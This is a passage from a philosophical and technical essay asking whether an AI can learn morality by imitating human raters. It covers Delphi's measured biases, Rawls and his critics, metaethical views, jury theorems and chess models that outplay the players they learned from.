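On either explanation, the drop counts in favour of learning from people. Their writing records their ideals as well as their habits, and Delphi responds differently to the two, so imitation can do more than reproduce the world as it is. But the ideals came from people too, and most Americans of the 2020s would readily say that poor people should be allowed to own property. The probe therefore shows little about rights that the raters themselves would deny to someone.

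The remaining failures, some about homeless people, are harder to explain by ambiguity. Jiang and colleagues suspect that deep-seated prejudices in the data are the cause, but concede that they could not easily separate bias from simple misunderstanding of a sentence.

### Whose judgments Delphi matches

Delphi's knowledge of other cultures is patchy. It correctly treats a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, although nobody trained it specifically on either country's manners. But it calls eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi mainly reflects one part of the American population in the twenty-first century.

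Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured this more directly in *NLPositionality*. They asked 612 volunteers from many countries to judge 300 situations from Social Chemistry, averaged the ratings within each group, and correlated these averages with Delphi's output, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.66 for people with a college education and 0.46 for those who had not reached high school. It was 0.66 for people in their twenties and 0.49 for those in their sixties; 0.61 for white participants and 0.50 for Black participants; and 0.64 for native English speakers and 0.54 for everyone else.

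The regional pattern is less clear. Participants from English-speaking countries had a correlation of 0.61, and five other regions came close, at 0.57 to 0.60. Latin America had the lowest correlation, at 0.41, and the Baltic countries had the highest, at 0.72. Some groups were small. The Baltic figure is based on 140 ratings, compared with more than 8,000 for the English-speaking countries. Averages of few ratings are noisy, and noise generally lowers a correlation even where opinions are the same. The study supports the view that Delphi fits some people better than others, but the exact gaps are uncertain.

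Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi with adapted versions of three questionnaires that psychologists use to map people's moral outlooks. They rephrased the items several times because Delphi's answers depended on wording. The answers ranked personal autonomy above community and religion, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. The answers also favoured treating everyone's welfare equally but rejected harming one person for the greater good. In earlier studies, young, liberal and highly educated Westerners tended to answer this way. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's answers reflect the views of the kinds of people who supplied most of its training labels.

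The match is plausible, but part of it is inferred. None of the five datasets included its workers' politics, so Fraser and colleagues relied on research showing that Mechanical Turk workers in general lean liberal. They also tested version 1.0.4 of the public demo, which the developers had already updated to prevent racist and sexist answers, and those updates may explain some of the pattern. Some answers didn't fit the pattern. People who base morality on autonomy and harm tend not to condemn a family for cooking and eating its dog after a car has killed it, but Delphi called this wrong, along with the acts in four similar stories.

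Delphi also labelled 11 of 16 merely odd acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. People who had rated these acts in an earlier study saw almost nothing immoral in them. Talat and colleagues noticed the same confusion in the developers' own examples, where drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad", though it is unwise rather than unethical. Jiang and colleagues chose to include social conventions, citing psychologists who deny that convention and morality can be clearly separated. Whether or not those psychologists are right, Delphi learned a mix of ethics, etiquette and prudence.

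A single verdict also hides disagreement among the raters. An early version of the demo answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby", and version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues compare these answers with a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it illegal, a split that neither answer conveys. A model could instead predict how opinions divide, as Lourie and colleagues did with Scruples, or it could model each rater separately. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) models raters separately and finds recognisable types, such as raters who see moral content in many texts and raters who seldom do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) treats disagreement over moral scenarios as meaningful rather than as error, and warns that majority labels can obscure minority views. These methods describe people's beliefs more fully,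 but somebody must still decide what to do when people disagree.

### Is Delphi descriptive or normative?

Jiang and colleagues, who developed Delphi, reply to critics that they never claimed its verdicts were moral truths. They distinguish the claim that people think abandoning babies is bad, which describes a belief, from the claim that abandoning babies is bad, which prescribes how to act, and say that Delphi makes only the first kind. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions around the world since 1981 without endorsing them. As part of the same defence, they say that they want to limit researchers' own value choices and admit that Delphi is only half of Rawls's method. They also say that Delphi should not give people moral advice.

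Talat and colleagues reply that a system which issues moral verdicts is already normative. Anyone who calls an act wrong is making a claim about how the world ought to be, whatever they intend. If Delphi were a tool for describing opinion, they argue, its developers should have tested it against surveys, ethnographies and other established methods, and would have had no need to speak of a "moral textbook" for machines. Talat and colleagues allow that a well-trained model might match a poll of the population that supplied its data, taken when the data were collected, but they expect nothing more.

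The comparison with a survey is weaker than the developers suggest. Survey results show how many people in which country gave each answer. Delphi outputs "it's wrong" without indicating whose opinion this is or how many people share it. The developers could fix this by changing the output to something like "most of our raters would call this wrong", which would be accurate and would show how little authority the answer has.

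Talat and colleagues overstate their case too, because a sentence can contain the word "wrong" without being a prescription. A novelist can use the word in a character's speech without condemning anyone. How people and programs use the output matters more, and on this point the developers' own experiments support their critics. In one experiment, a language model wrote stories one sentence at a time, generating five candidates for each sentence. Delphi scored the candidates, and the program normally kept the one with the best moral score. Human readers rated the finished stories as more caring and fair than those produced by other methods. This may be a sensible way to get kinder stories, but it uses Delphi's verdicts to control what another system does.

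Jiang and colleagues' claim to have limited their own value choices is only partly true. They did not write the verdicts, but they chose the datasets, and they included the Social Bias Inference Corpus specifically to counter prejudice. They made a larger choice in the human-rights probe. If Delphi's only task were to describe its raters' views, denying homeless people a right would be an error only if the raters would have granted it. Jiang and colleagues count it as an error regardless. They are open about this, calling the Declaration a prescriptive constraint and noting that its ban on slavery excludes the opinions of anyone who supports slavery. The choice is easy to defend, but not on the grounds that the raters' verdicts required it.

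Fraser and colleagues question how useful even a perfect description of people's moral judgments would be. Knowing that 70% of raters think an act right and 30% think it wrong does not tell a machine what to do. Their example is the Moral Machine, an online study in which people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The majority preferred the car to hit overweight people rather than athletes, a preference that Fraser and colleagues think nobody should build into a car. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes a small network that predicts choices in such dilemmas with 77% accuracy, and proposes ways to remove the network's bias against criminals. The network learned that bias by matching the crowd's judgments, so the reason for removing it has to come from outside those judgments.

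## Do people's judgments settle what is right, as usage settles grammar?

The network that learned a bias against criminals copied its raters accurately, and the people who want to remove the bias think the raters were wrong. Nobody could correct English speakers in the same way. If they all say "an apron", an engineer who prefers "a napron" has no grounds for saying they are wrong. Philosophers raised this difference as an objection to Rawls within three years of *A Theory of Justice*.

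### Objections to the comparison with grammar

Thomas Nagel argued in *Rawls on Justice* (1973), a review of *A Theory of Justice*, that a sentence is English if native speakers agree in accepting it, but an act may be innocent even if everybody condemns it. He added that a persuasive ethical theory can change people's moral intuitions, while a persuasive theory of syntax does not make a sentence sound right to speakers who reject it.

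R. M. Hare made a similar objection in *Rawls' Theory of Justice* (1973). Linguists can test their theories against what native speakers say because speakers' intuitions are the final authority on their own language. A philosopher who tests a theory against people's moral judgments learns what those people believe, which Hare classed as anthropology. Such an account could be accurate about a society and still leave open whether anyone should live as that society recommends.

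The words "in the end" are needed because speakers' first reactions can mislead a linguist. Most people reject "The cat the dog the man owned chased ran away", although it follows the rules of English. Linguists overrule this reaction based on other sentences the same people accept, such as "The cat the dog chased ran away", which uses the same construction once instead of twice. They never have to claim that speakers are wrong about English as a whole, whereas a moral reformer may have to claim that nearly everyone is wrong about nearly every case of a certain kind.

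Even if usage settles what "wrong" means, it doesn't follow that whatever English speakers call wrong is wrong. Hare argued against this inference in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He imagined a missionary among people who have a word they use to commend, as the missionary uses "good". They apply it to people who are bold and take many scalps, while the missionary applies "good" to the meek and gentle. If each word simply meant whatever its community applied it to, the two words would have different meanings and the two sides would have nothing to argue about. But they plainly do disagree. In contrast, a Scot who says "the car needs washed" is not disagreeing with a Londoner who says "needs washing". Usage can therefore establish that "good" is a word for commending things, but not which things deserve to be commended.

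In *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), Peter Singer argued that a society's agreement in condemning something does not show how anyone should act without a further premise, such as that the society is likely to be right. He saw no reason to accept such a premise in general, since intuitive judgments may be left over from abandoned religions, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped a group survive. He also objected that if fitting people's judgments makes a theory valid, two societies with different judgments could have conflicting theories that are both valid.

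For Delphi, the missing premise would have to connect "our raters call this wrong" with "you should not do this".

### Mikhail's defence of Rawls

Mikhail thinks these critics overlook how Rawls meant to get from the description to the norm. The justification comes from the original position. Rawls designed it to respect everyone's freedom and equality, so that whatever people agreed to there would be fair because of how they reached it. If the principles they would choose also fit considered judgments, the theorist has shown that common-sense morality has a rational foundation.

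People's judgments are also some check on the original position. People are surer that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust than of any account of a fair choice. If the original position led to principles that permitted such discrimination, Rawls would have reason to change its conditions.

Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* had already explained why judgments deserve this authority. If reasonable moral principles exist, we can presume that principles which capture the considered judgments of competent judges will at least approximate them. Rawls chose the judges' traits because they help people find things out, and he chose the conditions of judgment to exclude known sources of error. He expected individual leanings to cancel out over many judges and cases. He also argued that nobody would trust principles that captured the judgments of people under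 severe duress. A description of considered judgments therefore gives people a reason to accept the principles that capture them, though further argument may defeat that reason.

Mikhail finds more support in a footnote where Rawls cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman on induction, which means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Philosophers had long tried and failed to prove that induction is justified. Goodman advised them to distinguish less sharply between justifying induction and describing how people ordinarily do it. No one can certify induction without relying on it, so an accurate account of the rules that careful people follow may be all the justification there is. Mikhail suggests that Rawls viewed morality similarly, but warns against taking the parallel too far, because Rawls also required moral principles to be rational to choose.

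Another reason for caution about the parallel is that bad inductive habits often fail in ways people can see. A gambler who bets on red because black has come up ten times in a row will find that red comes up no more often than before. But a community that misjudges what it owes to outsiders may never notice its mistake.

O'Neil's *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* answers the charges of subjectivism and relativism. Rawls counts only judgments on which competent judges agree, and O'Neil argues that objectivity, in ethics as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. O'Neil allows that different societies might have conflicting, equally valid sets of judgments, but thinks this unlikely. O'Neil also argues that any moral theory must appeal to a consensus at some point. Singer cannot easily escape this argument, because a philosopher who starts from self-evident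 principles still depends on people to find them self-evident.

Daniels (2010), another defender of Rawls, gives up much of the comparison with grammar in *On some methods of ethics and linguistics*. He accepts that describing a speaker's competence may be the main task of a theory of syntax. But moral philosophy must also choose between competing moral conceptions, and showing that a person's judgments follow certain principles does not make that choice. Mikhail objects that Daniels has changed the subject, since Rawls presented moral theory as a study of human psychology. Even so, Rawls asked theorists to separate their role as observers, who describe the structure of people's moral conceptions, from their role as people with moral beliefs of their own, who apply a conception they may regard as correct. Daniels and Mikhail disagree about what counts as moral theory, but both treat justifying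 a moral conception as a further problem after describing it.

### Does the defence cover crowd verdicts?

Mikhail's reply is a much better defence of Rawls than of a model trained on unfiltered verdicts. The presumption in favour of considered judgments comes from the conditions under which people make them, and Delphi's raters met only some of those conditions. They had nothing to gain from calling it rude to run a blender at 5am, and they mostly judged the kind of everyday case that Rawls preferred. But Rawls also required a careful inquiry into the facts and a fair chance for everyone concerned to put their side, and he excluded hypothetical cases. A post on "Am I the Asshole?" gives only one party's account of a quarrel, and many other examples in the Norm Bank are a few words long and describe no particular person.

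A majority label also leaves out most of what makes a judgment worth trusting. Brink (2009), in *Common Sense and First Principles in Sidgwick's Methods*, distinguishes judgments that are informed, reflective and stable from those that are confidently held and those that are widely shared. A majority label records only agreement, which raters can reach with or without thinking hard about the case.

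Rawls's presumption also favours principles, which people can use to criticise what they or others do. His example is the Inquisition, which defended itself by arguing that heretics increased the number of the damned and so harmed other people's interest in salvation. Rawls draws from considered judgments a principle that nobody may deny one person's claim for the sake of another's without evidence that the two conflict. The inquisitors had no such evidence, so by this principle they acted unjustly. A theory that begins by describing judgments can therefore condemn an institution that many people supported. Delphi outputs "it's wrong" without a principle that anyone could apply in this way.

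With this defence, Mikhail concedes a good deal to Singer. A description of people's judgments does need a supplement, and Rawls provided one when he argued that people would choose his principles in fair conditions. Delphi's training includes nothing comparable. If its developers added a sound argument of this kind, they could justify some of Delphi's verdicts, but the justification would come from the argument rather than from imitating people's judgments.

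### Averages and the weight of an ox

Talat and colleagues make a related objection to machine learning. They cite a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. Averaging suits this problem, they argue, because an ox has a single weight that anyone can verify. Moral questions have no single answer that people can verify by observation, so treating the average verdict as correct is a "category error".

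Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. A model trained on judgments from those places could learn the prejudice, and its users might mistake the average view for the correct one. Talat and colleagues regard ethics as a continuing debate in which people dissent from accepted norms and sometimes change them, as opponents of slavery did. They call averaging existing judgments "populism without democracy" because it relies on majority opinion without letting anyone take part or argue back.

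Hare's objection is different. He denied that people's judgments have authority over what is right, a position that is compatible with moral facts existing or not. Talat and colleagues argue from the absence of an answer that people can check. A moral realist, who believes that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, would reject part of this argument. The average guess was close because the ox had a weight, and it would have been just as close if nobody had ever weighed the animal. Without a way to check moral answers, it is hard to confirm that averaging has worked, but this does not show that averaging must fail.

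Talat and colleagues also seem to assume more than their argument allows. They believe that discrimination against Roma people is unethical even where most people approve of it. If the majority is mistaken, there must be something for it to be mistaken about. They could answer that societies improve their norms through debate rather than by discovering facts, but debate improves a norm only if some outcomes are better than others. On either account, a majority's approval does not make discrimination right, and that is enough to show that morality is not simply the average judgment.

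The contest also shows that matching a crowd can succeed for a different reason than it does in grammar. English speakers make a sentence correct by settling on it, so a model only has to match them. Guesses at a fair do not affect the ox's weight, and would not even if everyone guessed two tons. Matching the average guess works only because the guesses happen to centre on the truth. The ambitious conclusion about morality follows only if people's verdicts either settle what is right, as usage settles grammar, or estimate it well, as the guesses did.

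### Views that make rightness depend on people

Whether people's judgments settle what is right or only estimate it depends on what makes an act right. That is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

On the simplest view, right conduct is whatever most members of a society approve of. If so, a model can learn morality from human judgments as it learns grammar from corpora. The majority could not be wrong about morality, just as English speakers cannot be wrong that "the keys are" is grammatical, and a model that always predicted the majority's opinion would always be right. Its developers would only need to sample people who represent the society. Delphi's developers did not do this, since their raters were too few and too alike.

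The view that people's judgments settle what is right has consequences that few philosophers accept. Suppose a woman thinks abortion is wrong and learns from a poll that most people in her country disagree. On this view, the poll shows that she is wrong. She would probably reply that she knew she was in the minority and that the majority is mistaken, and that reply makes sense. The view also implies that a reformer contradicts himself if he says "most people accept this, and it is wrong", and that a propaganda campaign can make an act right by persuading most people that it is.

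Gilbert Harman defended a subtler relativism in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). He argued that a group's morality rests on a tacit agreement in which each member intends to follow certain principles, on the understanding that the others do too. Lewis's account of linguistic convention has a similar structure. Harman used his account to explain why people usually think harming someone is worse than refusing to help. Rich and poor both gain if nobody harms anyone, but the rich would lose by a demanding duty to help, so a bargain between them would include a strong rule against harm and a weaker one in favour of helping.

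On Harman's view, the group's agreement is the target, but members can still misapply the principles they share. Suppose a group agrees never to cause animals pain merely for convenience, but its members boil lobsters alive because they all believe lobsters feel nothing. If lobsters do feel pain, the whole group is wrong by its own standard, and a model trained on its verdicts will be wrong too. Speakers have much less room for this kind of mistake in grammar, because whether "the keys are" is correct does not depend on any fact about keys. Most of a group's verdicts may well follow from its principles, so on Harman's view a model that imitates them could often be right. Imitation would still not be enough, because the model would also copy the verdicts that rest on false beliefs.

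Other philosophers define value by how people would respond in better conditions than their actual ones. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth explained rightness by the reactions of an ideal observer, an imaginary person who knows all the non-moral facts, vividly imagines how an act would affect everyone, and is impartial, calm and consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. Lewis gave people's actual values much less authority than he gave speakers over their language. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes not to crave it does not value the drug.

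A rater who reads one sentence and chooses a label falls far short of these conditions, and training rewards a model for predicting that actual rater. A large model may have learned far more biology than its raters, but if most of them call boiling lobsters acceptable, training pushes the model towards the same answer. Its extra knowledge can help it predict their verdicts without improving those verdicts. For Firth and Lewis, imitation suffices only where better-informed and more imaginative people would judge as the raters already do. They presumably would in many easy cases, such as whether it is wrong to abandon a baby.

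Rawls's theory of justice leads to a similar result. It bases principles of justice on what people would choose in the original position, where they don't know whether they are rich or poor. Delphi's raters did know, so their verdicts were not choices of that kind, though they can help test a theory about what those choices would be.

### Realism and expressivism

If moral realism is true, people's verdicts can only be evidence of what is right, as guesses are evidence of an ox's weight. Imitating them is then only as reliable as that evidence. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls assumes that people can know right from wrong as they can know truth from falsehood, and on that assumption he calls his method a likely way to tell when they do. A realist who trusts a crowd must make a similar assumption about the crowd. Many realists would grant that ordinary people know a good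 deal about morality, but would add that a model could agree with its raters on every held-out case and still be seriously wrong if the raters were.

J. L. Mackie's error theory, which he defended in *Ethics* (1977), does not support the inference either. Mackie argued that moral judgments are false because they presuppose objective values, and no such values exist. If he is right, a model could still learn which moral beliefs people hold, but there would be no moral truth for it to learn.

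Expressivists hold that people who call an act wrong are expressing an attitude such as disapproval, not describing the act. Even if there are no moral facts, a model that reproduces the crowd's attitudes can still miss something, because people can criticise and improve their attitudes. Hare also denied that moral judgments describe facts. He regarded them as prescriptions, which a speaker must be willing to apply to everyone in the same position. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagined a creditor who thinks he ought to have his debtor imprisoned, but who also owes money to a third man. The creditor can keep this judgment only if he accepts that the third man ought to have him imprisoned. A whole society of creditors could fail this test, which does not require moral facts.

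In Simon Blackburn's *Spreading the Word* (1984), to call a moral opinion true is, roughly, to say that it belongs to the best set of attitudes, which people would reach by taking every opportunity to improve the ones they have. When someone says "perhaps we are all wrong about this", they allow that better information or more sympathy might change everyone's mind. A model that copies the crowd's attitudes also copies their faults. Deferring to the crowd is itself an attitude that people can criticise, and an expressivist might consider it sensible for table manners but appalling for the treatment of a minority.

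### The conditions for the inference

A model that closely imitates raters is only about as accurate as they are. Suppose each case has two possible verdicts, acceptable and wrong, and exactly one is correct. A model matches the majority of raters in 93 cases out of 100, and the majority is correct in 80. The model is then correct in at least 73 cases, if it departs from the majority only where the majority was correct, and in at most 87, if it departs only where the majority was mistaken. A perfect imitator would be correct in exactly 80. Held-out agreement measures only how often the model matches the majority, so how often the majority is correct has to be established some other way.

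Learning morality by imitation therefore succeeds in the ambitious sense only if these raters' actual verdicts make acts right or wrong, or if their majority verdict is reliably right in the cases where people will use the model. The first condition holds if rightness is majority opinion and the raters represent the relevant majority. On the other views that allow for better and worse moral answers, someone must show that the second condition holds, and counting more verdicts will not show it.

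## Which of the raters' errors can a learner remove by itself?

A model that imitates people is limited by their accuracy, but the majority's accuracy can be very different from a typical rater's. If each rater is right two times in three, the majority of a hundred may be right nine times in ten. If the raters' mistakes tend to cancel out, a model trained on their verdicts can then do better than any one of them. An independent error, such as misreading a sentence, is one that a rater makes regardless of whether the others make it. A shared error is one that most raters make in the same direction on the same cases, as people with a common prejudice do.

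### What the training objective rewards

Training on verdicts minimises the average of the same penalty as training on text, here −log *p*(judgment | situation). Take one situation in which a share *q* of the raters call an act wrong and the rest call it acceptable. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of *p*, its average penalty is

L(*p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The slope of this curve is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the best possible model reproduces the raters' own distribution.

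The formula does not include whether the act really is wrong. Suppose the act is acceptable, but 70% of the raters call it wrong and a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.99. The model's average penalty is 3.23 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.61 for a model that reproduces the raters' 70–30 split. Further training would push the more accurate model back towards the raters' opinion.

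Collecting more verdicts makes the model's estimate of the raters' opinion more precise. Suppose 70% of raters would give the same verdict on a situation. With 100 verdicts, the observed share typically falls within about five percentage points of 70%, and with 10,000 it falls within half a point. A million verdicts would bring it closer still, even if the other 30% of raters are right.

### A thousand cases

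Suppose raters judge 1,000 cases, each with one correct and one incorrect verdict. On 900 ordinary cases, each rater is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The remaining 100 cases concern a minority group that many raters dislike, and on these each rater is right with probability 0.3.

A model that has learned these proportions perfectly can pick verdicts at random in the same proportions as the raters. This amounts to copying a random rater, and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. Or the model can always give the more likely verdict, which amounts to taking a majority vote. The table shows how a majority's accuracy changes with the number of raters.

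| Raters voting | Correct on the 900 ordinary cases | Correct on the 100 cases of prejudice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 72.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 83.7% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 90.0% |

With 101 raters, the majority is wrong about only one ordinary case in roughly 77,000. The model gets this large improvement without anyone telling it which verdicts are correct. Careless and tired raters make many mistakes of this sort, and a model that follows the majority will avoid most of them.

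Voting makes the results worse on the other 100 cases, where a random rater gets about 70 wrong and the majority gets all 100 wrong. Total errors fall from 340 to 100, but the remaining errors all affect the same group, which would have received fewer wrong verdicts if the model had copied raters at random.

Measuring held-out agreement would not reveal this. If the developers recruited a second panel of 101 raters, the model would match the new majority labels on more than 99.99% of cases. Comparing the model with individual raters would not help either, because it would agree with 70% of them on both the ordinary cases and the cases of prejudice. All 1,000 cases produce the same split of about 70 to 30, so the developers could not tell from the vote counts which 100 are wrong.

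A prejudice does this damage only if it makes most raters wrong. If it lowered each rater's chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.55, the majority vote of 101 raters would still be right about 84% of the time, and that of 1,001 raters almost always. Adding raters therefore corrects for a prejudice that misleads a minority of them, but makes the majority more likely to be wrong if the prejudice misleads most of them.

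Now suppose that the raters are English speakers judging 1,000 phrases, and that majority usage determines which are correct. The 100 disputed phrases are like "an apron", which most speakers prefer although an old dictionary lists "a napron". The votes are the same as before, but the majority is now right about all 1,000 phrases. The 10% error disappears because it consisted entirely of cases where the majority differed from some other standard, and the old dictionary is not a standard for modern English.

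### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same chance of being right, greater than one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. Similarly, a coin weighted towards heads will almost always land heads more often than tails if it is tossed enough times.

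In the thousand-case example, each rater is right 66% of the time overall. Applying Condorcet's theorem to that figure gives a majority of 101 raters that is right more than 99.9% of the time. The majority is actually right only 90% of the time, because the raters' errors are not independent over the whole set of cases. If one rater is wrong, the case is more likely to involve the prejudice, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

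Even people who vote in secret and never meet can make the same mistake because they saw the same misleading evidence, grew up with the same ideas or sat in the same hot room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these influences common causes and describes a dilemma for anyone trying to rescue the theorem by taking them into account. Votes may well be independent among cases that share the same common causes. But in some of those groups of cases, the common causes mislead people, and each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

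Dietrich and Spiekermann published a more realistic theorem in 2013 that allows for such cases. If voters are competent more often than not, larger groups do better but do not become infallible. Their accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither side. In the thousand-case example this limit is 90%, which even a million raters would not exceed.

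Jury theorems also require that the correct answer does not depend on the vote. Grammar can meet this requirement, because the usage of millions of speakers is settled before a researcher asks 101 of them. If correctness means agreeing with most speakers, then a randomly chosen speaker is more likely than not to be right about any given phrase, so Condorcet's competence condition holds by definition, even in difficult or emotive cases. In morality, the condition is guaranteed to hold only if rightness is majority opinion. Otherwise it may fail in cases where raters have something to gain or despise someone involved.

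Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a real panel can fall short of independence. The judges were nine language models from seven developers, and in the main test they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with a standard formula:

*n*(effective) = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

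Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been fewer than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

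These judges were models, so the correlation between their errors is little evidence about the correlation between people's. Kohli also took the majority vote of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so the study could not have detected a mistake that most of them shared. Even when the correlation is low, a panel's majority can be wrong about a whole class of cases. In the thousand-case example, the correlation between two raters' errors is only about 0.06, because the prejudice affects just one case in ten, yet the majority gets all the affected cases wrong.

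### A chess model stronger than its players

Chess provides an example of a model that outperforms the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters on records of human games from the website Lichess. Each model learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves, without being given the rules or a board. The researchers capped the players' ratings at 1,000 for one model, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for a third. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths.

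The results depended heavily on temperature, a setting that adjusts a model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it learned from people's play. Lower temperatures favour the most likely move, and near zero the model almost always plays it. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, for instance, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.84 and 0.16.

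At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500, so they were stronger than every player they had learned from.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that the low temperature is needed in an idealised setting, where several experts contribute equally to the data and the model has unlimited data and can fit any pattern. The best model then reproduces the average of the experts' distributions. If it samples from that average, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. As the temperature approaches zero, however, the model almost always picks the option with the highest average probability, which is in effect the winner of a vote among the experts. If that option scores better than the best expert, so does the model at any low enough temperature.

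Two imaginary chess players show how the vote can help. In a certain position, each plays the best move 40% of the time. Otherwise, the first plays a move that loses a queen, and the second plays a different move that loses a rook. A model trained equally on both players gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.3. At a low temperature, it nearly always plays the best move, although each player usually blunders.

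Voting can remove chess players' mistakes because the players blunder in different ways. A position often allows thirty or more legal moves, so the mistaken votes can be split among many of them, and the correct move can win even if only a minority choose it. If raters can only call an act right or wrong, all those who are mistaken give the same answer, so a correct minority always loses.

The third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data were not varied enough. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 may resemble a player rated 1,500 who makes extra random mistakes, while a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a player rated 2,000 who does the same. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in the 1,500 data did vary less than those in the other two sets. This fits the idea that stronger players share their remaining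 mistakes, though the researchers measured the variety of moves and did not measure shared errors directly. They say they have shown only that a model can remove errors, not that it can find solutions human experts could not.

The researchers measured each model's strength in games against Stockfish, so the measure did not depend on how often the model matched human moves. Without those games, they could not have told which two of the three models surpassed their teachers.

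### Other ways to surpass the raters

Three of the same researchers took the idea further in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, write about it. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. As in chess, there were many possible wrong answers, so the false beliefs rarely coincided.

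Abreu and colleagues also acknowledge that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions about it, so a majority vote may fail. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers, for example, write about legal questions more often than other people do, so a corpus contains a higher share of informed opinions about law than a random survey would. For two experts, they prove that the model can outperform both only if, on average, the better expert on a question is also more likely to write about it.

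This condition is doubtful in morality. Developers usually assign cases to raters regardless of what the raters know, so there is no reason to expect the better judges of a case to judge it more often. In ordinary writing, people do choose their subjects, but those who write most about a despised minority may be the people who despise it. The condition may well hold for other moral questions, since nurses probably write more than most people about how to treat the dying.

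A model can also combine knowledge that no single person has. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required two facts known to different experts. In a moral version, biologists in the corpus might report that lobsters feel pain, while other people argue that nobody should cause animals pain just for convenience. A model could conclude that boiling lobsters alive is wrong, even if nobody in the corpus had. The model would then have gone beyond its raters. Weak-to-strong generalization rests on a similar hope, that a capable model can learn more from a weaker teacher's labels than the teacher knows. But the model needs facts and arguments to combine, and training on the raters' verdicts can still teach it to give their answer instead.

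### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A developer might try to find out which raters are reliable and give their votes more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to do this when nobody knows the right answers. The problem came from medicine, where several observers record the same facts about a patient and sometimes disagree.

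*DAiSEE* (2016), which applied the procedure to labels for videos of students, describes its steps. A program first guesses the correct label for each item from the labels people gave. It then estimates how often each person departs from those guesses, and uses these error rates to make better guesses, giving more weight to people who seem reliable. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

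A simple version shows how agreement alone can reveal accuracy. Suppose three raters choose between two verdicts, and each is equally accurate whichever verdict is correct. Let *a*₁ be the first rater's accuracy, and let *c*₁ = 2*a*₁ − 1, so that *c*₁ is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. Define *c*₂ and *c*₃ in the same way. If the raters' errors are independent, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives

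2 × P(raters 1 and 2 agree) − 1 = *c*₁*c*₂

The other two pairs have similar equations, which makes three equations for three unknowns. If the first and second raters agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the learner can calculate that the raters' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70% without being given any correct answers.

The same equations have a second solution, in which the three raters are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Reversing every "correct" answer turns good raters into bad ones without changing how often they agree. People choose the first solution because they assume that raters generally do better than guessing, which they cannot confirm from the verdicts alone.

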